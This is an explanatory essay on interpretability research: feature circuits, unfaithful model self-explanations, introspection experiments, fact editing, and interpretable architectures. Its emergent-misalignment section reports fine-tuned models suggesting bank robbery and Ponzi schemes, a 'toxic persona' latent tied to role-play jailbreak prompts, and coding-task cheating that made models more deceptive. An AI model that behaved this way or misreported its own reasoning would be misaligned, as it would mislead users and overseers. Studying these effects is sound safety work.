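After a stroke, a doctor can often explain a patient's speech by pointing to the damaged tissue. Damage to part of a language model rarely explains its output as clearly. Even if researchers found a part dedicated to language, attributing an output to that part would be a poor explanation, because it would apply equally to a true sentence, a false one and a refusal, and would not help anyone predict which the model will write next.

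### What an explanation should contain

A better explanation names the features involved, the path between them, the inputs for which the path works, and how much of the behaviour it accounts for. Lindsey and colleagues come close to this in explaining why Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. One path leads from Dallas through Texas. Features that respond to the word "capital" also raise the scores of capital cities in general, and the two effects together favour "Austin".

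The researchers tested each step's prediction in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the ones that favour capitals, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that favour capitals, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

A feature can respond to a wider range of inputs than its label suggests. One feature in the same model helps to add numbers ending in 6 and 9, as in 36 + 59, but it is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. To give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model in effect adds 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Testing the feature only on written-out sums would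 have missed this use.

Explanations most often lack the last requirement. The path through Texas is only part of the cause of "Austin", because the model also uses a shortcut that skips the intermediate step. The agreement route in Pythia-1B is a better example, since disabling it removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. That figure applies to phrases like "The keys to the cabinet", and the route failed when the researchers added an adverb. Readers need both the figure and its limits to judge whether the route is a main cause or a minor one.

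### Fluent answers and sound answers

In large models, the MLP neurons that most influence a grammatical choice are largely different from those that most influence the answer to a reasoning problem. Good grammar is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning behind a sentence is good.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual markers of a conversation. The model had no information about who Batkin was, but it guessed "Pickleball" and went on to describe the game fluently. When they asked about him in a conversation, the model apologised and replied, also fluently, that it could not find a record of him.

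A modern model's correct and incorrect answers are also almost equally fluent. Suppose 99% of a model's correct answers and 98% of its incorrect ones are fluent. Seeing a fluent answer then multiplies the odds that it is correct by 99/98, so odds of 4 to 1 become about 4.04 to 1. A garbled answer would be more informative, because it would halve the odds.

A model's reasoning can remain unclear even when it gives a good answer and a persuasive rationale. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku was told about a 45-year-old man with fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and had to choose one further symptom to ask about. It chose chest pain and listed its reasons. The question was sensible because it helps to distinguish heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. But the model's features for acute coronary syndrome received only weak input from the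 listed symptoms. The researchers could not tell whether the model had compared the likelihood of the two conditions.

### A model's account of its own method

Asking a model how it reached an answer is much easier than tracing its features, but the model's explanation can be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two methods on 36 + 59. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one pathway estimated that the sum was near 92, another determined that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The attribution graph for this conversation contained the same features as the one for the sum alone, so the model had not switched to the method it described.

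A model's explanation of how it adds can differ from its actual calculation because it learns to explain addition from explanations that people wrote. Training reduces the model's error in predicting their words, and that error doesn't depend on whether the explanation matches the model's own calculation.

Models do have some access to their internal states. In the J-space experiments, changing an internal representation from soccer to rugby changed the sport the model reported thinking of. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related test called concept injection, in which researchers add the direction for a concept to a model's internal vectors and ask the model whether it notices anything. They can check the answer because they know which concept they added. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. The paper concludes that current models have a "limited,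 functional" form of introspective awareness, though the test puts them in a situation unlike any in training or normal use.

A model that mentions an injected concept may only be responding to the push towards that word. It is harder for that push to explain how a model notices the injection itself, because the direction for "bread", for example, has no direct connection to the idea of an injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes this argument and a rival explanation that Lederman and Mahowald investigated in 2026. In the rival explanation, the injection changes which words the model expects, so the text in front of it may look unusual. The model could then report an anomaly because of the text, without detecting anything about its own state.

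Answers in these tests also depend on how the researchers ask. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally denied that anything had happened, but its residual stream contained clear signs of detection that faded in the final layers. Adding a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

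With the document, the model's answers also contained 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would give $\log_2 9$, or about 3.17 bits, so the answers contained about a third of the maximum.

Training can greatly improve such reports. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Rivera and Africa trained models to detect steering with up to 95.5% accuracy and no false alarms, and to name 71.2% of concepts that had not appeared in training. This shows that the information is present in the model, but not that an untrained model uses it when it describes itself. Detecting an added concept is also a different task from describing how one adds two numbers, so success at detection gives little reason to believe the model's account of carrying the 1.

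### Where a fact is and where to change it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps an engineer choose where to edit it. They used causal tracing, which disrupts the subject of a sentence, then restores the original activations in one place at a time to see which restorations bring back the right answer. They compared the results with the success of ROME and MEMIT, two methods that rewrite facts by changing MLP weights.

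How well an edit worked was essentially unrelated to where causal tracing had located the fact. The editing methods ROME and MEMIT worked well in early and middle layers even when tracing had located the fact elsewhere. This finding held across several localisation methods, editing methods, models and datasets.

The residual stream helps explain why editing a layer can change a model's answer even if that layer doesn't store the fact. Suppose that layer 15 supplies "Paris" when a model reads about the Eiffel Tower. An engineer could change what layer 6 adds to the stream at the word "Tower", so that later layers respond as if the tower stood in Rome, without changing the original association. A successful edit in layer 6 is therefore not evidence that layer 6 stored the fact.

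In later experiments, researchers have often changed a model's output by changing features they had located more precisely. Replacing the Texas features with California ones, for example, made the model answer "Sacramento". But this swap changed activations temporarily, whereas Hase and colleagues studied permanent changes to weights. It also doesn't show that changes elsewhere would work less well. The study of accidental language switching is closer to a test of permanent edits, because its researchers reduced the switching by retraining a very small set of language-related neurons. That result would support using location to decide what to edit only if retraining an equally small set of other neurons reduced the switching less.

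### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. If the model kept each topic in its own module, fine-tuning it on insecure code should mainly have changed the code it writes.

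Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect after fine-tuning models on incorrect advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The effect also appeared when they used reinforcement learning, which gave the model a score for each answer instead of examples to copy.

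To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They took 1,000 latents whose activity had increased and steered the model with each one. The latent with the strongest effect responds to the speech of morally dubious characters in ordinary text, and to prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by asking it to play a character. Adding the direction of this latent, which they called the "toxic persona" latent, made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models.

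The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned many kinds of character from its original training text. Bad advice is more likely to come from a toxic character than from a helpful one, so strengthening the toxic character reduces the error on the new examples. This also brings out the character's other behaviour in answers about money or politics. This is the same kind of sharing that links a role to a style in the work on persona vectors.

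The steering result was partly to be expected, because the researchers selected latents for their effect on misalignment. Their test with mixed data is more convincing, because it showed that a problem could be detected from the toxic persona latent before it appeared in the model's answers. When only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the latent was already clearly more active, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

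The broad effect was also easy to suppress. Retraining the insecure-code model for 35 steps, with four examples per step, reduced misalignment to 0.1% when the examples were secure code and 0.5% when they were correct health advice. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on a different topic may therefore suppress the general behaviour while leaving much of the original change in place.

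Later studies support the main finding in other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that fine-tuning four open models on misaligned data strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for the assistant's identity. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

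In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering the fine-tuned model with an honesty direction from the original model lowered the rate to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method. The direction still had an effect after fine-tuning, but it did not capture everything that had changed.

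Emergent misalignment is also uneven. Cheating on real coding tasks made OpenAI's models more deceptive without making them broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning on text written by people caused broad misalignment only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect varied between questions, and that a model's activations before fine-tuning partly predicted how well aligned its later answers would be. The features a model already shares between topics may therefore help determine where misalignment spreads.

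A single latent can't explain this variety. Steering with the toxic persona latent produced more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. The OpenAI researchers say that understanding how such features interact may require tracing circuits. Their case was also unusually easy, because they already knew which behaviour they were looking for and could reproduce it at will.

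### Ordinary mixture-of-experts models

If shared parts make models hard to explain, developers could try to build models with more separate parts. Many already use mixture-of-experts models to save computation. In these models, a router chooses the experts for each token, which might also make each expert's function easier to interpret.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared mixture-of-experts models with ordinary "dense" ones, using twelve models in total. They trained probes to detect 58 concepts, including parts of speech and kinds of computer code, from one or a few MLP neurons. A single neuron inside an expert was often enough, while single neurons in dense models did much worse. The difference was greatest in models whose routers chose a smaller share of the experts. Total size does not explain the difference between the two types, because a mixture-of-experts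 model with 7 billion parameters did better than a dense model of the same size from the same family. However, each expert's probe was given only tokens that the router had sent to that expert, so the tokens were already partly sorted.

The researchers then had a language model describe hundreds of whole experts, based on the passages where each contributed most. Most descriptions were accurate enough for another model to recognise new examples. One expert helped complete chemical names, one responded to words such as "and", and one closed brackets in LaTeX, a system for typesetting documents. Another specialised in the provinces and districts of Iran. Many experts handle small linguistic tasks, so the router does not assign language to a single expert.

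To check the descriptions, Herbst and colleagues had a language model write new sentences for 30 experts in the model OLMoE. They checked the sentences by hand and measured how much each expert raised the score of a chosen word. The expert was usually among the top eight in its layer, but OLMoE uses only eight of the 64 experts in a layer for each token, so this means little more than that the router had chosen the expert. They also did not disable any experts. The result supports the descriptions of when an expert is active better than it supports claims about what the model needs the expert for.

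Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that experts are much harder to interpret. A router computes its scores with a single matrix, so tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores. Explaining why a token went to an expert therefore requires explaining the token's vector, which is the original problem. They found that when different models answered the same question, the experts they used overlapped by about 60%, no more than when they answered entirely different questions. In deeper layers, unrelated texts could activate nearly identical sets of experts.

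*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) also cites earlier evidence that experts often do several unrelated things. This evidence may be compatible with the descriptions of individual experts, because Herbst and colleagues based them on the passages where each expert contributed most. An expert that closes brackets when it is most active may do something else when it contributes less. A description of its strongest activity is useful but covers an unknown share of what the expert does.

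The router's design may also matter less than the training. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) compared an ordinary router with one designed to be interpretable. Both produced experts with similarly coherent topics when trained the same way.

### Experts with assigned jobs

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) decided in advance what each expert should do. Their design, MiCRo, copies every layer of an existing model four times to create experts for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. Each expert is meant to mirror a network in the human brain. At each layer, a router sends each token to one expert.

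The researchers first trained the four experts on 3,055 worked answers in which GPT-4o had assigned each sentence to one of them. They then trained the router on the same answers, and finally the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples. The experts' specialisation from the 3,055 answers largely persisted through the final stage.

MiCRo matched or beat comparable models on reasoning tests overall, though for the version based on a 3-billion-parameter model, the difference was significant on only some tests. Removing its logic expert greatly reduced scores on two mathematics tests, while removing its social expert slightly improved them. An engineer can therefore learn something useful about an answer by checking which expert handled it, and can change the model's behaviour by switching an expert off.

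The language expert is the least like a module. Removing it caused a significant drop on every benchmark, as one might expect if the other experts depend on it to process the questions. The language localiser also selected units mostly from the language expert in early layers but from the world expert in later ones, so assigning language to one expert did not put all the units that respond to language inside it.

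We also can't tell from an expert's name how it computes an answer. If the logic expert handles a sum, it might carry the 1 or combine an estimate with a final digit. Each expert is still a dense network in which features can share units.

### Models with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the calculations themselves readable. During training, they forced nearly all of a model's weights to be zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many units.

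Researchers trained sparse models on Python code and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. On average, these circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted code equally well. The circuit that decides whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark needs only nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies the kind to the end of the text.

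A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. Its attention head averages a bracket signal over all the preceding tokens, although the model's behaviour looks like counting open brackets. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. The sparse model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers also caused errors in the sparse model by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list.

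The explanation predicted mistakes that the researchers had not used to find the circuit, which is unusually good evidence for it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights and finds that many can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues could not keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They consider it infeasible to build leading models this way. They also trained sparse models to match the internal activity of a dense one, so that a change to a readable feature in the sparse model could be translated into a change in the dense model. Changing the feature that recorded the kind of quotation mark then changed the dense model's prediction, but a second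 example worked less well.

| | Ordinary mixture of experts | MiCRo | Weight-sparse transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is separate | Many experts whose jobs emerge in training | Four experts with assigned jobs | Small circuits for individual tasks |
| Main gain | Clearer neurons and rough descriptions of experts | Control over broad kinds of reasoning | Explanations that predict new errors |
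| Main cost or limit | The router's choices are hard to explain | Four copies of every layer to store | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
| Scale tested | Tens of billions of parameters | Up to 3 billion in the original model | Tens of millions of non-zero weights |

So far, the designs that work at a large scale give coarser explanations. The small circuits in weight-sparse models show that a model can be readable without a language module. These models are easier to read because each calculation uses few connections.

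### How much detail an explanation needs

For many purposes, a description of what a feature or expert does may be enough. A developer who wants to catch emergent misalignment can monitor the toxic persona latent without knowing which attention heads read it. Detailed explanations also quickly become impractical. Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple. They expect circuits for complex behaviour in capable models to be extremely large, and accept that some behaviour may "fundamentally defy simple description". If so, a tested summary would be the best available explanation of that behaviour.

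However, a summary can fit everything a model normally does and still be wrong about how the model does it. "The model counts brackets" correctly predicts behaviour on short lists, but only the averaging mechanism predicts the failure on long ones. The model's explanation that it carries the 1 has the same weakness. A person who forgets to carry when adding 36 and 59 gets 85. A model that gets the last digit right but estimates the sum poorly could just as easily answer 105, an error that the explanation does not predict.

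How detailed an explanation should be depends on its use. If a user asks why a model wrote *vous*, "because the message began with Madame" is a good answer, provided changing the greeting changes the pronoun. A company that wants to rely on the model when the greeting and the relationship call for different pronouns also needs to know which of the two determines the pronoun.
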